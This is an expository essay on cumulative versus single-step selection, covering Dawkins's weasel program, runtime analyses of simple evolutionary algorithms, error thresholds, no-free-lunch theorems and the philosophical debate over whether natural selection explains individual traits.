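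The assumption is realistic for simulations whose future depends only on their present state, such as one of a particle moving randomly along a line. If one run gets halfway to the threshold, researchers can restart from exactly that point as often as they like, and each restart is a proper draw from the runs that got halfway. The network study does something similar by saving the complete state of the simulator whenever a run reaches a new level.

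There is usually no such shortcut for a fixed object like a string or a design. The standard substitute is to copy a survivor and make many small random changes to the copy, rejecting any that take it below the current level. The copy gradually becomes less like its parent and more like a fresh draw, but it would take infinitely many changes to make it exactly like one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this approach, with random changes that also take account of the direction in which the score improves.

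The weasel program uses a much cruder substitute for drawing from the survivors' distribution. Each new string is one step away from its parent and inherits nearly all of its errors. Specifying the 28-character phrase takes 133 bits. With 250 strings per round, perfect draws from the survivors' distribution would gain about 8 bits per round and finish in around 17 rounds. Elsberry's run took 41 rounds, so crude copying loses surprisingly little on an easy problem like this one.

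### A proof for a search with one parent

Arthur's formulas assume that correct letters stay fixed, and the splitting formula assumes ideal draws. Computer scientists have proved a similar result without either assumption for the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps only one string at a time and is named for its one parent and one child. It starts with a random string of *n* bits. At every step it makes one copy, flipping each bit with probability 1/*n*, and the copy replaces the parent if it scores at least as well.

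The simplest test problem for this algorithm is OneMax, in which the score is the number of 1s. Random guessing takes 2ⁿ tries on average to find the string of *n* 1s, while the evolutionary algorithm takes about *e*·*n*·ln *n*, where *e* ≈ 2.718.

The proof is short. Suppose that *s* of the bits are still 0. One way to improve is to flip one of those bits and leave everything else alone. For any particular bit, the chance of this is 1/*n* × (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 1/(*en*). There are *s* such bits, so the chance of an improvement is at least *s*/(*en*), and the average wait for one is at most *en*/*s* steps. The algorithm never accepts a worse string, so it never has to repeat a stage. Adding up the waits from *s* = *n* down to *s* = 1 gives at most

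*en* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

which grows like *e*·*n*·ln *n*. This is the same sum as in the any-order case of the letter wheels, with 1/(*en*) as the chance of fixing a given bit.

Textbook proofs such as the one in *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) work with the average progress per step, called drift. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) uses this method to get an upper limit of *en*(1 + ln(*n*/2)), which accounts for a random string starting with about half its bits right.

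For *n* = 100, the simple formula *e*·*n*·ln *n* gives 1,252 steps, and the upper limit is 1,335. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) gives a much more precise formula, whose first terms are *e*·*n*·ln *n* − 1.89*n*. The full formula gives 1,069 steps. Random guessing would take 2¹⁰⁰ tries, or about 10³⁰.

The algorithm is not particularly efficient, because with *n* = 100 about 37 percent of the copies are identical to their parent and testing them achieves nothing. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) analyses a version that never tests identical copies, which reduces the main term of the expected number of tests from 2.72 to 1.72 times *n* ln *n*.

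The result also holds, up to a constant factor, if some bits count for more than others. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* includes a proof for every score that is a weighted sum of the bits. One example is the string's value as a binary number, in which the first bit is worth more than all the others combined. In a weighted sum, improving one bit improves the score whatever the other bits are, which is not true of many real problems.

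### The objection that the program knows its target

People often complain that the weasel program finds the phrase only because Dawkins put it there. The High Altitude Observatory asks its readers whether it is a serious objection that the program measures fitness against a known standard of perfection when biology has no such standard.

If the objection is about purpose, it has a good answer. The target in Arthur's model stands for whatever a blind process happened to reach, such as an eye. Any other string of 23 letters would have been just as hard to find. The model could also accept any sensible English phrase as a success, but that version would be much harder to analyse.

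The objection is stronger when it is about information. The program never copies letters from the target into a string, but its score depends on the target, so the program can use it to identify which strings are closer to the target. However, a filter can use the same score, and with 20,000 strings it still gets only about six letters right. Access to the target therefore can't fully explain the difference between the program and the filter.

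However, the copying procedure is fast only when the score rewards partly correct strings. If the complete phrase scored 1 and everything else scored 0, all wrong strings would tie, and keeping the winner of one round would not help in the next. No procedure could then find an unknown phrase in much less than half of 26²³ tries on average, which is what it takes to go through the strings without repeating any. OneMax would have the same problem if only the string of all 1s earned a point. A good combination lock likewise gives no sign when only some of its wheels are right.

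The models differ in how much information they give the search. The letter wheels and the guessing game of Wilf and Ewens show which letters are right. The weasel program uses only the number of right letters. The one-parent algorithm uses even less, only whether the copy scores at least as well as its parent. The OneMax proof shows that this comparison is enough for a fast search, as long as each right bit improves the score.

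The speed therefore comes from scores that reward partial success, and whether a real problem has such scores is a question of fact. If the intermediate steps score worse than the starting point, a search of this kind can get stuck. Steps that leave the score unchanged can also block some searches. In the word ladder from HEAD to TAIL, changing TEAL to TELL brings the word no closer to TAIL, so a search that required an improvement at every step could not follow that route. The one-parent algorithm could, because it accepts ties.

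Dawkins recognized that he had to argue this point for real organisms, and did so before he introduced the program. He wrote that an animal whose eyes can only tell the general direction of a predator is better off than a blind one. He also discussed the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests and whose chick then throws out the host's young. An earlier writer, C. E. Raven, had claimed that each of these habits is useless without the others, so they must all have appeared together. Dawkins replied that this is simply untrue, but he offered little evidence about cuckoos. Some evidence comes from cowbirds, which also lay their eggs in other species' nests. Their chicks usually grow up alongside the host's own, so the egg-laying habit can be useful without the eviction.

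## When repeated selection is cumulative and when it fails

Dawkins's original definition of cumulative selection includes some processes that are only filters. Even a truly cumulative process can do worse than random guessing on some problems.

### Stacked sieves

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Dawkins defined cumulative selection as selection in which the product of one sieving goes into the next. This usually happens through reproduction, but the definition allows other ways. Neander argued in *Pruning the Tree of Life* (1995) that the definition is too broad. The counterexample was a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober had described, a cylinder with a series of sieves across it, each finer than the one above. If you pour in beads of different sizes and shake the cylinder, only the smallest beads reach the bottom. The product of each sieving goes into the next, so the toy fits Dawkins's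 definition.

But the lowest sieve in a *progressive sieve* like this would select the same beads on its own, so the whole stack is equivalent to a single filter. Suppose there are ten sieves, and each lets through half of the beads that reach it. Out of 1,024 beads, one reaches the bottom, which is about 10 bits of optimization, or one per sieve. If you take out the top nine sieves, the same bead still reaches the bottom.

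Neander's repair was to require that an earlier round change the probable outcome of later ones. This needs a careful reading, because the upper sieves in a sense change the odds without changing which beads end up at the bottom. A bead that has passed nine sieves has an even chance of passing the tenth, while a bead straight from the box has a chance of 1 in 1,024. A practical test is to delete the earlier rounds and see whether the last round gives a worse result. The tenth sieve alone passes the same beads as all ten, whereas the weasel program, reduced to its last round and started from a random string, would gain about one letter.

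Neander illustrated the idea with a rigged lottery. The winning ticket has seven numbers, each between 1 and 30, so a random ticket's chance of winning is one in 30⁷, or about 21.9 billion. (Neander's article gives 656.1 billion, which is 30⁸.) Someone who buys a new random ticket every week has the same odds in the thousandth week as in the first. In the rigged version, the player keeps every number that matches and redraws only the others. Once two numbers match, the chance of completing the ticket on the next draw is one in 24.3 million, and once six match it is one in 30. The player needs about 77 draws on average, or 204 if they must match the numbers in order from left to right.

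Repeating a filter on a fixed set does help when the test is noisy. A bead small enough for the mesh may miss the holes on the first shake and fall through on the second. In the bell-curve model used earlier for hiring, an employer who picks the top scorer out of 1,000 candidates, using a test that correlates at 0.5 with true quality, gets someone 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on average. If every candidate takes four such tests and the employer averages the scores, the correlation rises to 0.76 and the winner averages 2.4. With ten tests the figures are 0.88 and 2.8.

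Retesting cannraise the average no higher than 3.2, the expected quality of the best person in the pool. It also removes only the errors that differ from one test to the next, so it cannot correct for an exam that always favours fast readers.

### Selection by persistence

Neander's criterion describes the effect that earlier rounds must have, but not what a process has to be like to produce it. Arthur proposes general conditions. A system undergoes cumulative selection on its features if:

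- the features vary over time;
- some states of the system persist longer than others;
- the system has memory, so that each state resembles the one before it closely enough for gains to last.

In the first version of Arthur's paper, from February 2026, the last condition was that the rate of variation must stay below an *error threshold*. The latest version calls this condition memory. The two amount to the same requirement, because a system that changes too fast loses its gains as quickly as it makes them.

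These conditions generalize Lewontin's recipe for natural selection by replacing survival and reproduction with *persistence*, which is how long a state lasts, so nothing has to die or have offspring. In the rigged lottery, a ticket with two right numbers lasts about six draws before it improves, while a ticket with six right numbers lasts about 30. Biologists and philosophers such as Frédéric Bouchard and W. Ford Doolittle had already argued that selection can work through persistence, mainly to explain living things that fit Lewontin's recipe badly. Much of that work broadened the idea of reproduction to cover them. Arthur prefers to keep the ordinary meaning of reproduction and to treat natural selection as one of several kinds of cumulative selection.

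Arthur also sets a standard for speed, which allows the time needed to find an adaptation made of *L* small changes to grow as a small power of *L*, but not exponentially. The letter lock meets this standard even when its letters must be found in order, but random spinning does not.

The table applies the three conditions to some of the cases in the latest version of the paper.

| Process | Features vary | Some states last longer | Memory | Cumulative |
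|---|---|---|---|---|
| One animal's genes during its life | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beads in stacked sieves | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Many species reaching a bare island at once | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Genetic drift | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Random guessing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A planet where life restarts from nothing after each collapse | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A grove of cloned trees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
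| An ecosystem that keeps receiving a few migrants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A planet where some life survives each collapse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Genetic drift is change in a population through chance alone, as when a neutral eye colour becomes common. Drift can accumulate over many generations, and some biologists think that such neutral changes built much of the complicated machinery inside cells. So accumulation can occur without selection, and the sieves are an example of the reverse.

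The grove of cloned trees is Pando, a quaking aspen that covers about 40 hectares and whose trunks all grow from one root system. Trunks die and new ones sprout, and those in good soil with few grazing animals last longer. A new trunk can sprout only within 30 to 40 metres of an existing one, so a favourable patch gradually fills with trunks that allow more to sprout nearby. If new trunks could sprout anywhere in the grove, good patches would still be somewhat denser because trunks live longer there, but this would only be filtering, and the density would not build on itself.

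When many species reach a bare island together, those that can live there stay and the rest disappear. This only sorts species by traits they already had, though the resulting ecosystem may look finely adjusted. When newcomers instead keep arriving in small numbers, each arrival slightly alters the existing ecosystem, and the more stable versions last longer.

Repeated selection on a single planet may or may not be cumulative. Timothy Lenton and colleagues have suggested that life on Earth may have collapsed and regrown repeatedly, and that we are likely to find ourselves in one of the more durable arrangements. If nothing carries over from one regrowth to the next, each is an independent draw, like a new lottery ticket every week. If seeds, species in sheltered places or chemical cycles survive the collapse, later arrangements can build on earlier ones. That would explain Gaia better than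 luck does, although meeting the conditions for cumulative selection wouldn't show that it happened.

### Does almost everything qualify?

Philosophers of biology have complained that selection by persistence describes nothing interesting. Arthur replies that the danger may instead be that it describes too many processes. The first version gives learning French as an example of a process that doesn't fit, since nobody learns it by making random sounds until French people start to reply. But Arthur counts a standard method of training neural networks as cumulative selection, and its changes are far from random.

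The worry seems justified. When someone gently jostles a bowl with a marble in it, the marble's position varies, it stays longer near the bottom than on the sides, and each position is close to the last. All three conditions hold, but explaining why the marble is usually near the bottom doesn't require a theory of adaptation.

One of Arthur's cases is fairly similar. DaisyWorld is a model planet on which white daisies cool the surface by reflecting sunlight and black daisies warm it by absorbing sunlight. If the planet is too hot, white daisies make conditions better for daisies and black ones make them worse, so the planet settles at a reflectivity that keeps it near a temperature that suits daisies. Reflectivity meets the three conditions. But it is a single number, and Arthur concedes in the latest version that calling it cumulatively selected adds little to the usual explanation.

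The speed standard can't exclude such cases, because it concerns how search time grows with the number of changes, and here there is only one feature to adjust. Arthur's definition of a complex adaptation works better: one that a random search would take unreasonably long to find from the same starting point. Legs on an animal whose ancestors had none certainly qualify. Slightly longer legs do not, and neither does a marble at the bottom of a bowl, since a few random placements would put it there. A process can meet the conditions and still have achieved almost nothing. The measure in bits can help to show how much it has achieved.

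### How much variation is too much

The word "memory" suggests that a process either has it or lacks it, but inheritance can be more or less faithful. The biochemist Manfred Eigen and the chemist Peter Schuster studied the limit in the 1970s for molecules that copy themselves. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, gives a simple version of their argument. If a molecule has *n* letters and copying gets each letter wrong with probability *μ*, a copy contains about *nμ* errors. If each error costs a fraction *s* of the maximum fitness, the errors together cost *nμs*. Selection can preserve the sequence only if this is less than 1, so

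*n* < 1/(*μs*)

If copying gets one letter in a thousand wrong and each error costs a tenth of maximum fitness, the limit is 10,000 letters.

Eigen noticed a paradox about early life. Modern cells use enzymes to correct copying errors. Before those enzymes existed, error rates must have been high, so sequences had to be short, perhaps too short to encode the enzymes.

The limit also shows why the number of rounds of selection can mislead, since what matters is how much copying takes place between them. In several animal species, mutation rates seem to be higher in males than in females, which Frank attributes to the greater number of cell divisions needed to make sperm. The extra copying produces more errors without any additional selection to remove them.

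Arthur calculates a similar threshold for the letter lock. Suppose that wheels showing the right letter are no longer fixed, and each spins again with probability *ν* every second. When the letters can come right in any order, the threshold is

*ν* = *μ*/((*b* − 1)(*L* − 1))

where *μ* is now the chance that a wrong wheel spins, *b* is the size of the alphabet and *L* is the number of wheels. For the lock this is 1 in 550. At that rate each wheel shows the right letter 22/23 of the time, and all 23 are right together about 36 percent of the time.

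Crossing the threshold doesn't cause sudden failure. If right wheels spin ten times as often, all 23 are right only about 0.02 percent of the time, but the phrase still appears within a few hours on average, compared with 10²⁵ years for a lock with no memory. With a much longer phrase, the same rate of spinning would make the wait impractically long.

For letters that must become correct in order, Arthur's threshold is about 1/*L* and does not depend on how often wrong wheels spin. This looks far too high. At the threshold, a lock with its first 22 wheels right would have a 61 percent chance each second of losing at least one of them, and a less than 2 percent chance of completing the phrase. Losing an early letter also loses the credit for every letter after it.

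Altenberg (2019), in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, argues that the sudden collapse at the error threshold comes from an assumption about fitness, although many biologists treat the threshold as a law that applies to anything that copies itself. Eigen and Schuster used a *fitness landscape*, an assignment of a score to every sequence, with a single peak. One sequence had high fitness, and all the others had equally low fitness. Once errors push a population off such a peak, selection cannot guide it back.

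Altenberg's counterexample is a landscape in which every harmful mutation multiplies fitness by the same factor. Selection then acts on each site separately, however long the sequence is. As the error rate rises, the population loses genetic information gradually, with no threshold. Altenberg measures this information by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the population that would exist without selection. For a genome of 10,000 sites, each with two variants, one of which halves fitness, Altenberg's formula implies that selection maintains about 8,600 bits at an error rate of 1 percent per site and about 3,200 bits at 10 percent. Frank's rule would limit the genome to 200 sites at the lower error rate and 20 at the higher.

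The model assumes an infinite population, but any real population would die out at the 10 percent error rate, because average fitness is less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of a perfect genome's. Altenberg treats extinction as a separate limit, which depends on how many offspring the organisms can produce. The example therefore refutes the claim that information must vanish at a critical error rate, but it does not show that high error rates are harmless.

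### Problems that defeat step-by-step search

A process can meet all three conditions and still make no progress if the problem does not reward partial success. The one-parent evolutionary algorithm, which flips each of a string's *n* bits with probability 1/*n*, illustrates this because it stays the same across problems. On OneMax, which scores a string by its number of ones, it needs about 1,100 tries when *n* is 100.

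When only the complete target scores anything, computer scientists call the search a *needle* problem, after the needle in a haystack. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, cites a 1999 result that the one-parent algorithm takes about 1.58 × 2ⁿ tries, compared with 2ⁿ for random guessing. The algorithm is slower because only 63 percent of its copies differ from their parents. A search that never repeated a string would take (2ⁿ + 1)/2 tries on average. *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* gives this as the best possible average for any method that learns about the problem only by testing strings.

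In a *jump* problem, the score rises with progress almost all the way to the target but is very low for the last few steps before it. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2021) describes this region as deceptive. The biological equivalent is a change whose intermediate forms could not survive. The algorithm quickly climbs to the edge of the gap, but if the gap is *k* bits wide, a single copy must then flip those *k* bits and no others, which takes about *e* × *n*ᵏ tries.

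With 100 bits, a gap of two takes about 27,000 tries, a gap of three about 2.7 million and a gap of five about 26 billion. Even 26 billion is tiny compared with the 10³⁰ tries that random guessing needs, because selection has already set the other 95 bits. So cumulative selection can still work when it has to cross one small gap. Raven claimed that none of the cuckoo's habits is any use without the others, which amounts to claiming that the gap is wide.

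How a search varies its candidates also matters. A version of the algorithm that flips exactly one bit at a time can never cross a gap, because it rejects every step into the bad region. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate, so it can cross one bit at a time, though this may take very long.

The worst case is a *trap*. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) defines it as OneMax with the string of all 0s changed from the worst to the best. Among the other strings, more 1s still means a better score, so a search that follows improvements moves away from the target and ends at the string of all 1s. From there it can improve only by flipping every bit at once, which has probability 1/*n*ⁿ, so the expected time is on the order of *n*ⁿ tries.

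*Merging variables* (2019) compares the evolutionary algorithm with random guessing, which needs at most about 2ⁿ tries on any *n*-bit problem. For a trap with 20 bits, guessing takes about a million tries and the evolutionary algorithm takes about 10²⁶, so a simple filter beats cumulative selection on this problem. Doerr explains that the algorithm can't do worse than this on any problem, because every copy has at least a 1-in-*n*ⁿ chance of being the best string, whatever its parent looks like.

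Doerr mentions that the same algorithm can take about as long on a practical problem as on a trap. The problem is to divide jobs among machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible.

The trap also shows that Arthur's three conditions are not sufficient for cumulative selection. The first version of the paper said they were, because the lottery model assumes nothing else and finds its target quickly. But one success doesn't show that every process meeting the conditions will succeed. The one-parent algorithm meets them on a trap just as it does on OneMax. Its strings vary, higher-scoring strings last longer, and each copy closely resembles its parent, yet the search takes far longer than Arthur's speed standard allows. Arthur does acknowledge that a word ladder may have no route from one word to another, but a route of small, viable steps should be a separate condition.

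Changing the search method can sometimes remove the difficulty. The 2020 paper on frequency fitness assignment tests a method that keeps whichever of two strings has the score that has come up less often so far, regardless of whether that score is high or low. The trap groups strings by score in the same way as OneMax but gives the groups different scores, so the method works the same way on both problems. In 3,333 runs, it performed almost identically on the trap and on OneMax.

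*Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* nevertheless gives (2ⁿ + 1)/2 as the best possible result for traps as well as needles. The two findings are compatible only if that figure applies to traps whose best string could be anywhere. When the best string is always the exact opposite of the apparent peak, a program can climb to the peak and then flip every bit, but without some regularity like this, no search method helps.

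### What the no-free-lunch theorem adds

These examples suggest that no search method is good at everything, and the *no-free-lunch theorem* makes this precise. It covers methods that never test the same option twice. All such methods, including random guessing, perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to options.

If every assignment of scores is equally likely, the scores of the options already tested carry no information about the rest. An untested string that differs in one letter from an excellent string is then no more promising than any other untested string. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates the result with two searches for a low value, one that moves downhill and one that moves uphill. If wins are weighted by their size, the uphill search does as well as the downhill one.

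Cumulative selection does slightly worse than this suggests. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that the theorem does not cover methods that retest options. The one-parent algorithm often retests the same string, so averaged over all possible problems, it is slower than guessing without repeats.

Some critics of evolution, including the intelligent design proponent William Dembski in *No Free Lunch* (2002), have taken this as proof that natural selection cannot work. *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2007) examines the assumptions behind this argument and concludes that the argument is irrelevant to evolutionary biology. The average includes every conceivable assignment of fitness to genomes. Nearly all of these are completely disordered, so changing one letter of a genome is as drastic as replacing all of it. But real organisms usually survive even though they differ from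 their parents by many mutations.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when the theorem holds for a set of equally likely problems. The set must be *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the scores of any problem in the set among the options always gives another problem in the set. Few sets are like this. With four options, each either good or bad, there are 16 possible problems. Shuffling can turn a problem into any other with the same number of good options, so a closed set must include either all or none of the problems with a given number of good options. Only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets meet this condition, and the proportion shrinks rapidly as the number of options grows. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people want to solve in practice are unlikely to form such a set. More recently, *Empirical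 Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) found differences in efficiency between groups of algorithms on small restricted sets of functions.

Escaping the theorem does not guarantee that cumulative selection will do well, though. A set consisting only of traps is not closed under permutation either, and there the evolutionary algorithm does much worse than guessing. Wolpert stresses that the distribution of real problems has to favour the particular method, not just be uneven. He expresses this as an inner product, a sum over all possible problems of how the method performs on each one multiplied by how likely that problem is to arise.

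Wolpert shows that trying several methods on past problems and keeping the best also requires an assumption. Without one, a scientist who always chose the method with the worst record would do as well, on average, as one who always chose the method with the best. Almost everyone would choose the best because they expect future problems to resemble past ones, and the theorem gives no reason to think this expectation is wrong. But it does mean that any claim about the power of cumulative selection has to specify the problems it will face.

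## Whether natural selection creates adaptations or only sorts them

Natural selection can keep or discard only what mutation has already produced. Some philosophers conclude that it never explains why a particular animal or person has the traits it has. If selection also didn't explain how new traits originate, evolution would be just a very large filter.

### The Negative View

Philosophers call this conclusion the *Negative View*. Robert Cummins and Fred Dretske argued along these lines, and Elliott Sober developed the argument in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). Cheng (2025), in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, retells Sober's example of a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but not why Sam, one of the children, does. Sam learned to read before the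 school applied the rule, and would read just as well without it.

In the same way, selection may explain why the human population consists of people with opposable thumbs. But mutation made the gene variants behind the thumb, and selection only removed some of the alternatives. Any one person has thumbs because of the genes their parents passed on and the way their body developed.

In *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, Birch (2012) uses a chameleon to illustrate an awkward consequence of the view. Someone could know exactly how a particular chameleon's body builds its long, sticky tongue and still wonder why the animal is so well equipped to catch insects. An account of its development doesn't seem to answer that, and if the Negative View is right, selection can't explain it for that particular chameleon either.

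### Neander's two-gene example

Karen Neander thought that Sober had considered only single-step selection. *Pruning the Tree of Life* separates three questions that people tend to run together:

- The *developmental question* is how an individual's genes, in a given environment, produce its traits.
- The *persistence question* is why a set of genetic instructions lasts and spreads once it exists.
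- The *creation question* is how those instructions came to exist in the first place.

Both sides agree that selection helps answer the persistence question and that the developmental question belongs mainly to embryology and genetics. Neander thought the dispute was about creation.

Suppose a complicated trait needs variant A2 of one gene and variant B2 of another, and the population starts with A1 and B1. A2 appears by mutation and spreads because it is useful by itself. Selection did not create the first A2, but by spreading it, selection makes the combination of A2 and B2 far more likely to arise. Once nearly everyone carries A2, a new B2 mutation will almost certainly occur in a carrier of A2.

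Suppose an organism reproduces asexually, with a million births per generation, and each birth has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying a new mutation from B1 to B2. The chance that a generation includes a newborn with both A2 and B2 is one in a million if only one of those births is to a parent with A2, but 63 percent if every parent has A2. By making A2 common, earlier selection changes what later rounds are likely to produce, which is Neander's criterion for cumulative selection.

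The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith adapts Neander's terms in a textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*. A *distribution explanation* takes a set of variants as given and explains how common each one is. An *origin explanation* explains why any individuals of a certain kind exist at all. Hugo de Vries, who gave the word "mutation" its modern meaning, held that selection is "only a sieve" and has nothing to do with the single steps of evolution. On this view, selection could provide only distribution explanations.

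Godfrey-Smith disagrees. Suppose a genetic background X needs just one more mutation to complete an eye. While X is rare, that mutation will nearly always occur in an individual without X. If selection makes X common, the mutation is more likely to occur where it would complete the eye, because each birth to a parent with X is another chance. This argument works only for traits that take several genetic changes. If a single mutation could produce a trait in any background, earlier selection would not make the trait more likely to appear.

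The number of carriers matters, rather than their share of the population. As Godfrey-Smith notes, eyes would also become more likely if every type multiplied, as rabbits of all kinds did for a time in colonial Australia. But growth without selection would require enormous populations. In the two-gene example, A2 starts with one carrier in a million. If shares never changed, the population would have to reach a trillion before A2 had a million carriers. If A2B2 then arose once in that trillion, the population would have to reach 10¹⁸ before A2B2 had a million carriers. Each further step would multiply the required population by another million. Selection avoids this because the useful type replaces the others within a population of fixed size.

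In antiquity, Empedocles and Lucretius both imagined an early age in which all sorts of creatures appeared and the monsters died out. This was variation followed by selection, but it happened only once. The survivors did not become the starting point for new variants, so the culling could not help explain where new structures came from.

### Sober's reply

Sober answered Neander in 1995 with an argument that doesn't depend on whether selection is cumulative. In one of his examples, quoted by Birch, a sweet tooth explains why a diner orders dessert, but not why the waiter brings cake rather than ice cream. Likewise, selection can explain why an organism exists without explaining why it has one trait rather than another.

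Sober also describes a small family tree of organisms that each have a single parent. Selection favours trait G over trait B. Organism 2 leaves no offspring, while organism 3 produces organisms 4 and 5, both with G. Organisms 4 and 5 would still have had G if organism 2 had survived and reproduced, and they would not have existed if selection had been strong enough to leave organism 3 childless. A change in selection alone would never have given organism 4 trait B, so Sober concludes that selection does not explain why it has G rather than B.

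According to Cheng, in 1998 Denis Walsh found the ambiguity behind the exchange. The statement that selection explains why someone in a population has a trait can mean that selection explains why the population contains at least one individual with the trait, or that selection explains why some particular individual has it. Neander's example supports the first claim, and Sober was denying the second.

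Making a variant more likely to arise can explain why the variant exists without explaining why its first bearer has it. With the invented numbers, the spread of A2 raises the chance that somebody is born with both variants from one in a million to 63 percent. But the newborn in which B2 appears had a parent with A2 and B1, and any child of such a parent has a one-in-a-million chance of having both variants, whether A2 is rare or universal. Similarly, buying more raffle tickets makes you more likely to win, but it doesn't improve the odds of ticket 417 or explain why that ticket won.

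### Could the same organism have had other parents?

That argument holds the newborn's parent fixed. Sober's classroom example may mislead because Sam existed before the school admitted anyone, whereas natural selection affects who is born. If an organism could have been born to different parents, a different history of selection might have given it different genes.

The assumption that an organism could not have had different parents is called *origin essentialism*. Mohan Matthen objected that population genetics does not support it, and proposed thinking of an organism as a container for genes. Tim Lewens replied that this would make it arbitrary which organism counts as which.

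Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, argues that Sober's opponents need a theory of identity as much as Sober does. Helgeson imagines explaining an arrival at work at 9:00 rather than 9:30 by having woken up that morning. In the alternative, Helgeson dies in the night and a colleague called Charlotte arrives at 9:30. The explanation fails because Charlotte is a different person. Similarly, a population with a different evolutionary past would contain different animals, so anyone who says that one of them is *this* animal with another trait has to say what makes it the same animal. None of Sober's opponents has given a worked-out answer.

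### Changing the test for an explanation

Birch accepts origin essentialism for the sake of argument and attacks Sober's test instead. Under this test, a cause helps to explain why one outcome occurred rather than another only if changing the cause would have brought about the other outcome. Suppose leaves on the line and a drivers' strike both prevent a journey from London to Paris. Removing only one obstacle would still leave the traveller in London, so by this test neither helps to explain the failure to reach Paris.

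Birch finds the same fault in a biological case. A moth is dark because its parents had the dark variant of a gene. Selection against pale moths was so strong that parents with the pale variant would have died before breeding, and the moth would never have existed. The test then absurdly implies that the parents' genes are irrelevant to the moth's colour.

Birch prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which involves taking the most plausible story in which the alternative happens and working out what would have had to be different. For a particular stick insect to have resembled a leaf, its ancestors would have needed other mutations and also different selection, since the actual selection would have eliminated the forms in between. On this account, selection does help to explain why the insect looks like a stick.

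Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, replies that asking why this insect looks like a stick rather than a leaf takes the insect's existence for granted. In Birch's alternative story, the insect needs different selection to be born, while different mutations determine what it looks like. The moth case has the same flaw. Given that the moth exists, pale parents would have made it pale, so Sober's test gives the right answer.

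Witteveen seems to be right about the question as Sober poses it, but that question is very narrow. It takes the insect's existence and ancestry as given, and with them almost everything that selection contributed. Cheng points out that one can just as reasonably ask why this insect both exists and looks like a stick, and selection is part of that explanation.

Cheng nevertheless thinks the Negative View is false as a universal claim, even on the restricted question, and offers three kinds of counterexample:

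- Two strains of microbe compete to live inside an animal, and the animal's trait depends on which strain it hosts. Had selection favoured the other strain, the same animal would have had the other trait.
- A bacterium acquires a gene from another species of bacterium, in which selection had preserved it.
- A gene on a male mouse's X chromosome stops sperm without it from maturing, so all his offspring are female. Selection among genes explains a trait of the mouse.

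These examples show that selection can affect an individual without determining whether it exists. They don't quite refute Witteveen's version of the Negative View, which says only that selection within a population can't explain the traits of individuals born into that population, because in Cheng's cases selection acts on one population (such as microbes or genes) and changes a trait of something outside it. Gene transfer between neighbouring bacteria of the same species would be a better counterexample.

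Witteveen might classify such a transfer as part of the bacterium's development. Witteveen deals this way with a case from Lewens, in which a trait develops normally only if enough of an animal's neighbours have it and selection keeps their numbers up. The classification protects the Negative View but brings it close to being true by definition.

### What the dispute means for optimization

If selection did not influence which variants arise, evolution would be a filter over mutations. Even 10⁴⁰ independent variants would then provide only about 133 bits of optimization, enough to find the 28-character version of Dawkins's phrase. Finding the exact sequence of one haemoglobin chain would take about 631 bits, although many other sequences would presumably also work.

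Defenders of the Negative View don't have to accept any of this. Walsh observed that the creation question is about types of trait, whereas Sober's argument is about particular instances of them. According to Cheng, Sober confirmed in 2020 that the view was never about whether selection is creative. Helgeson adds that the dispute is over the philosophical interpretation of the examples, not their biology. Both sides can therefore accept that the spread of A2 raises the chance of the combination to 63 percent. A calculation of search time estimates when *some* individual will have both variants, regardless of which individual that is or whether it could have had other parents.

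The weasel program shows that the two issues are separate. Random copying, not selection, determines whether a particular copy of a given parent has the right letter in a particular place, so a version of the Negative View applies to every string in the run. Even so, the program finds the phrase in about 41 rounds.

Biologists have a separate dispute about whether selection is creative, and this one does bear on the speed and direction of evolution. Stoltzfus (2012), in *Constructive neutral evolution*, traces it to Darwin, who thought of selection as shaping a mass of tiny differences, much as a child shapes sand into a castle in which no single grain matters. In more recent *origin-fixation* models, one distinct mutation appears at a time and either dies out or spreads through the whole population. Stoltzfus describes selection in these models as a sieve and mutation as the source of novelty,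 so which mutations occur, and how often, helps determine evolution's direction and speed.

Selection can act as this kind of sieve and still be cumulative. Each mutation that spreads becomes part of the genetic background for the next one, so the population searches the neighbours of its current genotype, then the neighbours of the genotype that replaces it. The one-parent evolutionary algorithm works in much the same way.

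Stoltzfus also describes accumulated changes that look like an achievement of selection but need not be. In some single-celled organisms called ciliates, genes are stored in scrambled pieces, which the cell puts in order before using them. A gene in six pieces can be arranged in 23,040 ways, and only one of them is unscrambled. If the cell could already reorder the pieces, scrambling would do no harm, and random rearrangements would lead away from the unscrambled arrangement far more often than back to it. Ending up with some scrambled arrangement scores practically zero bits, however intricate the gene looks, because nearly every arrangement is scrambled.

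## How much selection gains per generation

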